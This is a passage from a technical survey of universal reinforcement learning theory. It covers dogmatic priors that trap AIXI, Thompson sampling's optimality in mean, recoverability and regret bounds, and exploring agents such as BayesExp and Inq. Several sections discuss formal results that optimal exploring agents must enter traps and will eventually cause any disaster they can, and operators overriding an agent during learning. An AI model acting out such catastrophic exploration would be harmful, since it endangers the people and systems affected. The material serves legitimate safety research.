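With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent values a departure at no more than 0.0099. It therefore follows a policy from which it expects 0.02 per step, even if every other action would give a reward of 1. The condition concerns expected reward, which converges to the policy's true value as the agent gains experience. If that value stays clearly above 0.01, the agent never leaves the policy once its estimate is accurate. If its expected reward falls below 0.01, it may leave, since it then has little to lose.

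A dogmatic agent can get stuck on any bandit arm that gives some reward, or in any rewarding loop of a Markov decision process. Leike and Hutter also consider a prediction task with a policy that gets only every third bit right. The dogmatic agent averages a reward of 1/3 per step, while random guessing would average 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead is an exception. When it can foresee that the policy's next prediction will be wrong, it expects almost no reward from following the policy, and so has nothing to lose by deviating.

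A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring even if it knows that every mistake is reparable. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a punishment of 459 steps covers 99% of the remaining discount weight, so for the agent it is almost as bad as permanent punishment. Leike notes that in the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, a similar prior can trap a Bayes-optimal agent whose effective horizon is bounded. Hutter's positive theorem for that class avoids this by requiring the horizon to grow.

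### Seven bits

A prior based on program length depends on the programming language, or formally, on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. This dependence is mild for prediction, because the number of errors on a deterministic computable sequence is at most proportional to the length of its shortest program, and switching machines changes that length by at most a constant.

Leike and Hutter show that no comparable result can hold for AIXI. On the machine that yields the dogmatic prior, any program for the original machine needs at most $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Seven extra bits would add only a bounded number of errors to a predictor's total, but they can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for as long as that policy yields enough reward. This is because a predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed,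 while the dogmatic agent never sees what would have followed a different action.

### Expected value as the standard

These results count against AIXI only if an agent ought to succeed in every environment it considers possible. A Bayes-optimal agent only has to maximize expected value under its own prior, which it can do in the heaven-and-hell pair. If it gives $\nu_a$ the weight 0.9, it takes $a$ for an expected value of 0.9, the highest possible. It is still Bayes-optimal if the true environment is $\nu_b$ and it goes to hell. With equal weights, either action is optimal.

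The standard is always attainable, but which policies meet it depends on the prior. An agent with the weights reversed takes $b$ and assigns the first agent's policy a value of 0.1. Leike and Hutter extend this to all computable environments. For any deterministic version of AIXI, they construct a prior that puts almost all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If that weight is 0.99, the original AIXI's policy has an expected value of at most 0.01 under the new prior, and any policy that starts differently has at least 0.99. Conversely, every computable policy, including doing nothing, is almost optimal under some universal prior.

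Pareto optimality does not depend on a prior. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival policy does better in one environment, there is another where, after a point at which their actions differ, the rival gets the minimum reward forever and the original policy gets the maximum.

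### Is it rational to stop?

Cohen and colleagues argue that asymptotic optimality is itself dangerous, and they think it is reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might miss a huge benefit for the rest of his life.

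A participant in an online debate about Leike and Hutter's result, *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, imagines two theories of physics that both fit all observations so far. An experiment could tell them apart, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Suppose that destruction has value 0, that life without the experiment has value 0.5, and that the knowledge gained would raise this to 0.6 if the second theory is true. The experiment is then worthwhile only if the first theory has a probability below 1/6. An agent forced to explore at a minimum rate, regardless of this probability, would sometimes have to run the experiment when it is a terrible gamble. The participant concludes that an agent should maximize expected value under a prior that is better than merely universal.

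Critics reply that nobody has said how to find such a prior, and that the agent cannot correct a bad one by itself. One example in the debate is a version of AIXI that prints "I am stupid" over and over because it expects eternal punishment for printing anything else. This belief is false, but the agent never prints anything else, so it never finds out. People who worry about a risky physics experiment can learn about the laws of nature in safer ways, but the dogmatic agent has no safe way to test its belief because it expects the same punishment for any other output.

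Another participant proposes a learning phase in which operators override the agent's actions. If they forced the dogmatic agent to depart from its policy and it received a reward, that would immediately refute its belief that departing leads to hell. But a prior might favour an environment exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun, and no learning phase could safely test that belief.

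Bayes-optimality doesn't always make an agent cautious. Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent receives a reward of $c$ per step and has an untried button that leads to heaven with probability $p$ and otherwise to hell. It presses the button if $p > c$. With $p = 0.5$, an agent that receives 0.6 per step doesn't press it, while one that receives 0.4 does and risks losing all future reward.

The defence is more convincing in Cohen and colleagues' example than in the dogmatic one. In theirs, the agent gives up after a failed test, and a fairly even prior leaves less than a 1% chance that it is wrong. The dogmatic agent's confidence comes entirely from its prior. Leike and Hutter call such a prior unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They mention that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive natural machines from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but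 failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

Extra exploration can restore weak asymptotic optimality under any prior, but Leike and Hutter warn that the agent must then take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They leave open what a good optimality criterion would be.

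## 2016: Thompson sampling and the recoverability assumption

A Bayes-optimal agent weighs all its hypotheses together, so a hypothesis with little weight may never influence what it does. In 2016 Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter studied an agent that acts on one hypothesis at a time. They proved that the expected gap between the optimal value and this agent's value tends to zero in every environment of any countable class, even if the class contains traps. They also found a condition on the environment under which a vanishing gap implies sublinear regret.

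### Acting on one draw from the posterior

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for bandits, where it attains optimal regret. The agent draws one environment from its posterior and acts as if that environment were true. It therefore acts on an environment with a posterior weight of 1% in about 1% of its draws, whereas that environment might never affect the decisions of a Bayes-optimal agent.

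For general environments, the agent needs a prior over a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ that contains the true environment $\mu$, and a decreasing sequence of positive numbers $\varepsilon_t$ that tends to zero. It repeats two steps:

1. At step $t$, it draws an environment $\rho$ with probability $w(\rho \mid h_{<t})$.
2. It follows an optimal policy for $\rho$ for the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, which is one effective horizon.

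Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested Thompson sampling for general environments in 2010, with a new draw at every step. Their convergence proof required a finite class and two strong technical assumptions. Leike and colleagues adopted the longer periods from Malcolm Strens, who proposed in 2000 that the agent keep each draw for about as many steps as it needs to plan ahead. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore for an entire effective horizon at a time, and following one draw for that long ensures that it does.

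In the previous section's example, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, and action 1 gives a reward of 1 from an unknown time onward, or never. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent stops taking action 1 after a failed try at time 100, when the models in which it eventually becomes rewarding have a total weight of 1/103. A Thompson-sampling agent still draws those models occasionally. If its periods last 44 steps (the horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$) and action 1 becomes rewarding at time 200, the agent needs about 110 further draws on average, or about 5,000 steps, to discover this. From then on it always takes action 1.

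If action 1 always gives a reward of 0, an agent that draws the wrong model loses reward because it persists with action 1 for the whole period, even though the first reward refutes the model. It loses 22 units of reward in 44 steps, while a single try would have lost half a unit.

### Why the gap shrinks

The guarantee is *asymptotic optimality in mean*. For the Thompson-sampling policy $\pi_T$ and every $\mu \in \mathcal{M}$,

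$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_T}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_T}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The gap always lies between 0 and 1, so this is equivalent to the probability of a gap larger than any fixed positive amount tending to zero. The theorem places no condition on the discount function.

Leike explains informally why the result should hold. Some environments in the class have optimal policies that also do well in $\mu$, so the agent loses little by drawing one of them. If the agent draws an environment that overstates the reward available in $\mu$, it receives less reward than expected and that environment loses weight. An environment that understates the available reward is harder to detect, because $\mu$ may behave exactly as that environment predicts while the agent follows the environment's optimal policy. Such an environment loses weight when the agent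 draws a better one and receives more reward than the first environment predicted. The agent keeps making such draws because the weight of $\mu$ does not tend to zero.

This reasoning is easy to make precise for deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, a bad policy can earn good rewards by luck, and Leike and colleagues use a statistical argument instead. They measure the disagreement between two environments under a policy $\pi$ by the total variation distance

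$$D_m(\nu^{\pi}, \rho^{\pi} \mid h_{<t}) = \sup_A \big|\nu^{\pi}(A \mid h_{<t}) - \rho^{\pi}(A \mid h_{<t})\big|,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that $\nu$ and $\rho$ give to any event $A$ up to step $m$. If the distance is 0.02, no event has probability 0.50 in one environment and more than 0.52 in the other. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of $\pi$ up to step $m$ differs by at most the same amount.

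Under the mixture's predictions, the expected posterior weight of an environment after the next percept equals its current weight. Since the weight is also bounded, it converges with probability 1. A finite set of environments therefore eventually holds almost all the weight, and the weight of each stays above some positive number $w_{\min}$. With high probability, this set includes $\mu$.

**Predictions converge under the agent's own policy.** A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the mixture's predictions approach the true environment's on the history the agent produces. This holds whichever environment in the class is the true one, so the posterior-weighted average distance between the environments and the mixture also tends to zero in expectation. As in Hutter's 2002 proof, going from an average over the class to the single environment $\mu$ multiplies the bound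 by the constant $1/w(\mu)$.

**The agreement extends to other policies.** The previous step can hold for a Bayes-optimal agent that is still wrong about every action it avoids. But the Thompson-sampling agent chooses at random among the optimal policies of the environments it still considers plausible. The horizon in the proof can start at any step within a period, so it can extend past the next draw. With probability at least $w_{\min}^2$, the agent draws the same environment $\nu$ for both periods and follows its optimal policy $\pi^*_\nu$ throughout. So if two environments disagreed substantially under $\pi^*_\nu$, they would also disagree under $\pi_T$, by at least $w_{\min}^2$ times as much.

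**Agreement about predictions becomes agreement about value.** Suppose $w_{\min} = 0.1$ and each plausible environment differs from the mixture by less than 0.0001 under $\pi_T$. Any two of them then differ by less than 0.0002 under $\pi_T$, and by less than 0.02 under the optimal policy of any plausible environment. Allowing another 0.01 for rewards beyond the horizon, their values for such a policy differ by less than 0.03. If the agent draws $\rho$, then

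$$V^*_{\mu} < V^{\pi^*_{\mu}}_{\rho} + 0.03 \le V^{*}_{\rho} + 0.03 < V^{\pi^*_{\rho}}_{\mu} + 0.06.$$

The optimal policy for $\rho$ is therefore within 0.06 of optimal in the true environment. The agent may never learn which environment is the true one. Its posterior only has to concentrate on environments it can no longer distinguish from $\mu$.

The proof gives no rate of convergence. If $w_{\min}$ is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same conclusion requires the disagreement under $\pi_T$ to be ten thousand times smaller, and $w_{\min}$ can be arbitrarily small. The proof also divides by prior weights, so it does not cover uncountable classes, in which the true environment typically has prior probability zero.

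### Detours that never cease

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, one action gives a reward of 1/2 per step and the other starts an unrewarded detour. After one step on the detour, the agent can turn back or continue. In the environment $\nu_k$, continuing leads to a reward of 1 from step $k$ on. In the true environment, $\nu_\infty$, continuing only delays the return by another step.

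A fruitless detour at step $t$ rules out every $\nu_k$ with $k \le t$, but the later ones keep their weight until the agent takes another detour. The agent therefore keeps drawing some $\nu_k$ from time to time and, with probability 1, takes infinitely many detours. One step into each detour, turning back is optimal and has value $\gamma/2$. The agent instead continues, following the optimal policy for the $\nu_k$ it drew, which has value at most $\gamma^2/2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these values are 0.45 and 0.405, so a gap of at least 0.045 recurs infinitely often, even though the probability of such a gap at step $t$ tends to zero as $t$ grows.

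In the earlier bandit example, an agent that pulled the bad arm with probability $1/t$ was strongly optimal, because its value was an average over a random choice it had not yet made. Here the agent has already made the choice, and the first step of the detour reveals it. Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new environment at every step could give strong optimality, under strong assumptions about the discount function, but Leike considered this very inefficient in practice. They did not know whether any randomized policy could be strongly optimal, and Cohen and colleagues answered that question three years later.

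### The open question of weak optimality

Lattimore and Hutter's weak criterion requires the time average of the gap to tend to zero along a single run. It neither implies optimality in mean nor follows from it. For example, a deterministic agent that pulls a bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal because these steps become increasingly rare. But the agent is certain to pull the bad arm at each of them, so under geometric discounting its expected gap does not tend to zero.

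For the other direction, take a bandit whose arms give rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose that at each step $2^n$, the agent decides with probability $1/n$ to pull the bad arm until step $2^{n+1}$. At step one million, $n$ is 19, so the agent pulls the bad arm with probability about 5%. This probability tends to zero, so the agent is optimal in mean. But because the decisions are independent and the probabilities $1/n$ sum to infinity, the agent spends infinitely many of these stretches on the bad arm. Each stretch is as long as all the time before it, so the average gap returns to about 1/2 infinitely often.

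Later papers have blurred the distinction between optimality in mean and weak asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues called the Thompson-sampling agent weakly asymptotically optimal in their 2019 paper on a strongly optimal agent, and again in 2020. Both times they cited the 2016 paper, which proves optimality in mean and explicitly leaves weak optimality open. Leike's thesis also leaves it open, and *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a summary of the results by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, claims only convergence in mean. The 2020 paper adds an intuitive explanation, that the agent tests substantially worse policies less and less often. This is not enough because, as the bandit example shows, mistakes can become rarer and still last too long.

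The claim cannot hold for every discount function. Let $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, so that the total discount weight from step $t$ onward is $1/t$, and return to the two-action example, with action 1 never giving reward. If $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, a draw at step 1,000 determines the agent's policy until step 100,000. If the agent draws a model in which action 1 already gives reward, it receives no reward in all that time. Its gap is at least 1/4 from step 1,000 to step 50,000, so the average gap over the first 50,000 steps is above 0.24. Models keep their posterior weight until the agent tests them, so draws like this recur forever with probability 1, and the average gap cannot tend to zero. The same happens with geometric discounting if $\varepsilon_t$ falls so fast that the periods become as long as the agent's past.

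A proof of weak optimality would therefore have to assume at least that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ becomes negligible relative to $t$. BayesExp, another exploring Bayesian agent, is weakly optimal under a similar condition. No published proof appears to settle whether Thompson sampling with such short periods is weakly optimal.

### The 2016 recoverability condition

A vanishing gap says nothing about reward that the agent has put out of reach. To derive a regret bound, Leike and colleagues need an assumption about what past mistakes do to future value. They call an environment $\nu$ *recoverable* if

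$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_{\nu}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

One agent follows the optimal policy $\pi^*_\nu$ until step $t$, another follows any policy $\pi$, and both act optimally from then on. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values must tend to zero as $t$ grows, for every $\pi$. In the heaven-and-hell environments, the difference is 1 at every step after the first. In the example of a one-way door between rooms with rewards of 1 and 0.3, it stays at 0.7.

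Ryabko and Hutter's recoverability condition concerns the upper limit of the undiscounted average reward and allows recovery to take arbitrarily long. Their value-stability condition limits recovery time relative to the agent's age. The 2016 condition limits recovery time relative to the effective horizon, so the same environment can be recoverable under one discount function but not another.

*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (2024) makes a related distinction by splitting regret into three parts: the reward lost before period $n$, the later loss due to the state the agent is in by then, and the *expected residual regret*, which comes from its decisions from period $n$ on. The residual part is zero for an agent that acts optimally from period $n$ on, however bad its state. After the wrong turn through the one-way door, all further losses belong to the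 second part. Asymptotic optimality controls something like the residual part, and recoverability limits the loss due to the state.

### What a ten-step mistake costs

Suppose an agent makes a mistake and receives no reward for ten steps, then 1 per step as before. The mistake lowers its value by the share of the remaining discount weight that falls on those ten steps. With geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.9$, this share is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, no matter when the mistake happens.

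With the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the remaining weight is $\Gamma_t \approx 2e^{-\sqrt t}$, and the share lost is $1 - e^{\sqrt t - \sqrt{t+10}}$. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, the share lost is $10/(t+10)$.

| Step $t$ | $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$ | $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 39% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 65% | 0.5% | 0.001% |

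The mistake is the same in every cell of the table. It matters less to an older agent in the last two columns because the effective horizon grows. For the middle column,

$$H_t(\varepsilon) \approx 2\sqrt t\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^2,$$

which for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 940 steps at $t = 10{,}000$ and 9,230 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. (The approximation that Leike and colleagues print lacks the factor 2.)

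In a weakly communicating process with finitely many states, the expected time to get back to the best long-run reward has a bound that doesn't depend on $t$. If the effective horizon grows without limit, this time becomes a negligible fraction of the horizon, so the process is recoverable. Leike and colleagues note that this also holds when the agent only partially observes the underlying state.

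With a bounded horizon, such processes are in general not recoverable. At $\gamma = 0.9$, even a mistake that sets the agent back a single step reduces the value by 10%, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery over time. Bandits are an exception because the arms stay the same whatever the agent has done, and the difference in the definition is therefore exactly zero for any discount function.

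### From a vanishing gap to sublinear regret

If the true environment is recoverable and the discount function meets three conditions, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The conditions are that every discount weight is positive, the weights never increase, and $H_t(\varepsilon)/t$ tends to zero for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

The proof compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with $\pi_m$, a policy that collects the most expected reward over the first $m$ steps. For large $t$,

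$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_m}_{\mu}[V^{\pi_m}_{\mu}] \le \mathbb{E}^{\pi_m}_{\mu}[V^{*}_{\mu}] \approx \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[V^{*}_{\mu}] \approx \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[V^{\pi}_{\mu}],$$

where all values are those after $h_{<t}$. The inequality holds because no policy exceeds the optimal value. Recoverability gives the first approximation, since both policies leave the agent with almost the same prospects. Optimality in mean gives the second.

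Let $d_k$ be the expected reward of $\pi_m$ at step $k$ minus that of $\pi$. The chain of comparisons shows that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a step $t_0$, the same for all $m$, such that

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k d_k < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

This limits the discounted loss from every late step on, but regret is the undiscounted sum of the $d_k$. Lemma 12 of the 2016 paper converts one into the other:

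$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} d_k \le t_0 + (m + 1 - t_0)\,\varepsilon + H_m(\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

To prove it, Leike and colleagues write the plain sum from $t_0$ to $m$ as a combination of the discounted sums that start at $t_0$, $t_0+1$ and so on up to $m$. For $t > t_0$, the sum starting at step $t$ has the coefficient $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t - \Gamma_t/\gamma_{t-1}$. The weights $\gamma_t$ must be positive because the coefficient divides by them, and they must never increase because the coefficient must not be negative. The discounted sums also include rewards after step $m$, and correcting for these produces the term with $H_m(\varepsilon)$.

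Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $t_0 = 1{,}000$ and the weights are $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. After a million steps, the three terms are about 1,000, 9,990 and 9,420, so the regret is at most about 20,400, or 0.02 per step. As $m$ grows, the bound per step approaches $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the regret per step tends to zero, but the proof doesn't determine how large $t_0$ has to be.

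Each condition on the discount function rules out a way for an agent to lose reward without losing discounted value. If every even step has weight zero, a bandit agent can pull an arm with no reward at every even step and still have the optimal value. If the other arm gives a reward of 1, the agent's regret after a million steps is 500,000. Oscillating weights can have the same effect. Suppose odd steps have a thousand times the weight of even ones, and in each pair of steps the agent can get either 0.01 at the odd step or 1 at the even step. An agent that maximizes discounted value takes 0.01 every time, and over a million steps it collects 495,000 less reward than if it had always taken the 1.

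The condition on the horizon keeps the last term of the lemma's bound small relative to $m$. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, $H_m(0.01)$ is $99m$, so the bound is useless. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent with a linearly growing horizon might repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its horizon exploring.

Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. The agent does not need to know in advance that its environment is recoverable. Its class can include both heaven-and-hell environments and other environments with traps, as long as the *true* environment has none. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for the class as a whole, because the theorem gives no guarantee in unrecoverable environments.

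### The converse fails

Sublinear regret does not imply optimality in mean. Leike and colleagues show this with a deterministic agent that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so its regret grows logarithmically. If the arms give rewards of 1 and 0 and discounting is geometric, the agent's value is below the optimal value by at least $1 - \gamma$ at every bad pull, or 0.1 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Because the agent is deterministic, this gap is certain to occur at those steps, so the expected gap does not converge to zero.

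The example relies on the bounded horizon, because a single step eventually carries almost no weight when the horizon grows. A similar example works with a growing horizon if the agent stays on the bad arm for longer. With weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, about $1.39\sqrt t$ steps hold half the remaining weight at step $t$. An agent that makes this many bad pulls in a row starting at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a gap of about 1/2 at the start of each run. It loses only about 3,400 units in the first million steps, and its regret grows like $\sqrt m$.

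Regret adds up all losses since the start, so a rare lapse hardly affects the average. Optimality in mean measures future loss from each step separately, so a lapse that fills much of the horizon counts in full, however long the agent has behaved well.

### When the optimal policy has linear regret

The theorem also applies to the policy that maximizes discounted value with full knowledge of the environment. This policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment, but may not without recoverability. For example, one action might give a reward of 1/2 per step forever, while another gives 1 per step for seven steps and 0 forever after. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second action is worth $1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$, compared with 0.5 for the first, so the optimal policy takes it. Over a million steps, it collects a total reward of 7 instead of 500,000.

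The agent's gap is zero at every step, so it makes no error by its own standard. It has nothing to learn, so better exploration would not help. The definition of recoverability excludes this environment because it uses the *absolute* difference between the two expected values. Here the optimal policy leads to the worse position, with value 0 instead of 0.5.

If the horizon is bounded, even temporary damage can make regret linear. Suppose that the seven good steps are followed by 1,000 steps without reward, after which the agent faces the same choice again. This process is communicating. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent chooses the seven good steps every time and averages 0.007 per step, against 0.5 for the alternative. Regret is therefore linear even though the process has no traps, so geometric discounting can make the theorem's conclusion false as well as making the theorem harder to apply.

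If the horizon grows, 1,000 steps without reward eventually outweigh seven good ones, and the agent stops accepting the trade. It can still accept a permanent loss if the reward beforehand lasts long enough. For example, with weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, an agent at step one million would give up a reward of 1/2 per step forever in return for a reward of 1 per step for about 1,390 steps.

### Comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy

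Thompson sampling can explore far more than is worthwhile. Leike and colleagues consider $n$ bandits with $n+1$ arms each. In all of them, arm 1 gives a reward of $1 - \varepsilon$. In bandit $i$, arm $i+1$ gives a reward of 1 and the remaining arms give 0. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough (below 1/11 for $\gamma = 0.9$), a Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever. A Thompson-sampling agent never pulls arm 1, because that arm is not the best in any of the bandits. Instead, the agent tries $n/2$ arms on average before it finds the one with a reward of 1. After $n$ steps, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret is $\varepsilon n$ and the Thompson-sampling agent's is $n/2$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the regrets are 10 and 500.

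The ranking reverses if the agents run for longer. The Bayes-optimal agent continues to lose 0.01 per step, so its regret passes 500 after 50,000 steps and reaches 10,000 after a million, while the Thompson sampling agent loses nothing more. The $n/2$ figure assumes that the Thompson sampling agent draws again as soon as an arm turns out to be the wrong one. If it followed each draw for 44 steps, as the general algorithm requires at $\gamma = 0.9$ and a horizon tolerance of 0.01, it would lose about 22,000 units before finding the right arm.

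A different prior can make the Thompson sampling agent act more like the Bayes-optimal agent. Some classes contain their own Bayesian mixture $\xi$, and the designer can give it a prior weight of, say, 0.99. The posterior weight of $\xi$ never changes, because $\xi$ always predicts what the mixture predicts. The agent then follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its draws and explores in the others. By setting the weight closer to 1, the designer can make the expected value the agent loses, measured under its own prior, as small as they like.

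### Treasure and traps

Optimality in mean gives an agent no more incentive to avoid traps than the older criteria do. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one contains hidden treasure. Suppose the two environments in the heaven-and-hell pair have prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the prior is accurate. A Bayes-optimal agent always acts as if it is in the likelier environment, so it goes to hell in 10% of runs. A Thompson sampling agent acts as if it is in the less likely environment in one run out of ten, which raises the proportion to 18%.

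Repeated opportunities make the difference much larger. Suppose an agent receives 0.9 per step and has a button that leads to heaven in one environment and to hell in the other. The first environment has a prior weight of 0.001. A Bayes-optimal agent never presses the button. A Thompson-sampling agent presses it as soon as it draws the first environment, and nothing it observes before then changes the weights. If it draws an environment every 44 steps, it has about a 90% chance of pressing the button within 100,000 steps, and it eventually presses it with probability 1. If the prior is accurate, the Thompson-sampling agent ends up in hell in 999 runs out of 1,000.

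## 2013 to 2020: reaching strong asymptotic optimality, and the proof that it is dangerous

A Thompson-sampling agent explores only incidentally, because it acts on whichever environment it has drawn without considering what it might learn. Agents in another line of work estimate how much an experiment would teach them and explore when they expect to learn enough. In 2019, three researchers used this approach to build the first agent proven to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. A year later they proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, cause any disaster that it remains able to cause.

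### Measuring what an experiment teaches

The entropy of the agent's weights, $\mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$, measures in bits how uncertain the agent is about its environment. With 1,024 equally likely environments it is 10 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single one out. If the agent has seen history $h$ and then experiences $h'$, its *information gain* is

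$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh')\, \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

Suppose two environments have weight 0.5 each. An observation that settles which one is true has an information gain of 1 bit, and one that moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 has a gain of 0.28 bits. A coin toss has a gain of 0 bits if both environments predict a fair coin, even though its result is unpredictable. Leike contrasts agents that seek information gain with an earlier kind that sought unpredictable percepts and so got distracted by noise.

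Before acting, the agent can calculate only the *expected* gain of a policy, which is large when the policy would lead to different outcomes in the environments the agent considers plausible. Over its life, the agent cannot expect to gain more than $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, and the proofs below all depend on this limit.

Blind exploration can easily miss features of an environment that appear only at exponentially rare moments, a case Cohen and colleagues mention. If a feature appears only at steps 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, an agent that takes a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ has at most a 0.2% chance of exploring at one of those steps. An agent that calculates its expected gain from exploring can wait for those steps.

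### BayesExp

Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds bursts of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. It uses a sequence of thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero. At each decision, the agent computes the largest expected information gain that any policy offers over one effective horizon, the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. If this gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step and checks again.

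When BayesExp is not exploring, no policy has an expected gain above $\varepsilon_t$. The expected gain is an average over environments in which the true environment $\mu$ has weight $w(\mu \mid h)$, so the divergence between the true predictions and the agent's is at most $\varepsilon_t / w(\mu \mid h)$ under every policy. With a weight of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.001 bits, the divergence is at most 0.01 bits, so by a standard inequality the agent's probability for any event within the horizon is off by at most 0.06. This bound also covers the consequences of actions the agent has been avoiding, which a Bayes-optimal agent can mispredict forever.

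Exploration also becomes rare. Each burst has an expected gain above the current threshold, so the agent expects at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)/\varepsilon_t$ bursts up to step $t$. The average number in the true environment can be larger by a factor of up to $1/w(\mu)$. With an entropy of 10 bits, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$, the bound for the first million steps is 316 bursts of at most 344 steps each, or 11% of the time. For the first $10^{12}$ steps, it is 10,000 bursts of at most 688 steps each, or 0.0007% of the time. The average gap therefore tends to zero, and BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, if the thresholds fall slowly enough relative to the growth of the horizon.

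*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) also combines a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one. It proves bounds on sample complexity, the number of steps at which an agent falls short of the optimum by more than a given margin. The survey *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) and *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) both state that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

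BayesExp commits to each burst of exploration for an entire horizon. If the burst brings no reward, the agent's value drops sharply when the burst starts. An agent that keeps doing this, however rarely, is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

### Inq and its expeditions

Cohen, Catt and Hutter solved this problem with an agent that can abandon an experiment at every step. They call it the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. An *expedition* of length $m$ is a plan that specifies the agent's action at each of $m$ steps, depending on what it has observed since setting out. For every length $m$, Inq considers the most informative expedition that starts now, and also those that started $k$ steps ago for each $k$ below $m$. It takes the next action of such an expedition with probability

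$$\rho(h_{<t}, m, k) = \min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain expected from the expedition when it began and $\eta$ is a constant chosen by the designer. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. An expedition of length $m$ has $m$ possible starting times, so all expeditions of that length together have probability at most $1/(m(m+1))$. These bounds sum to 1 over all lengths.

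To complete an expedition of length $m$, Inq generally has to choose it $m$ times in a row. At the cap, the chance of this is as follows:

| Length $m$ | Highest probability per step | Chance of completing the expedition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | about $4 \times 10^{-31}$ |

Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but they do it because the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would plummet repeatedly.

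### Why exploration dies out

Inq's prior gives environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is again the length of its shortest program. The small extra penalty $\varepsilon$ on long programs makes the prior's entropy finite, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information.

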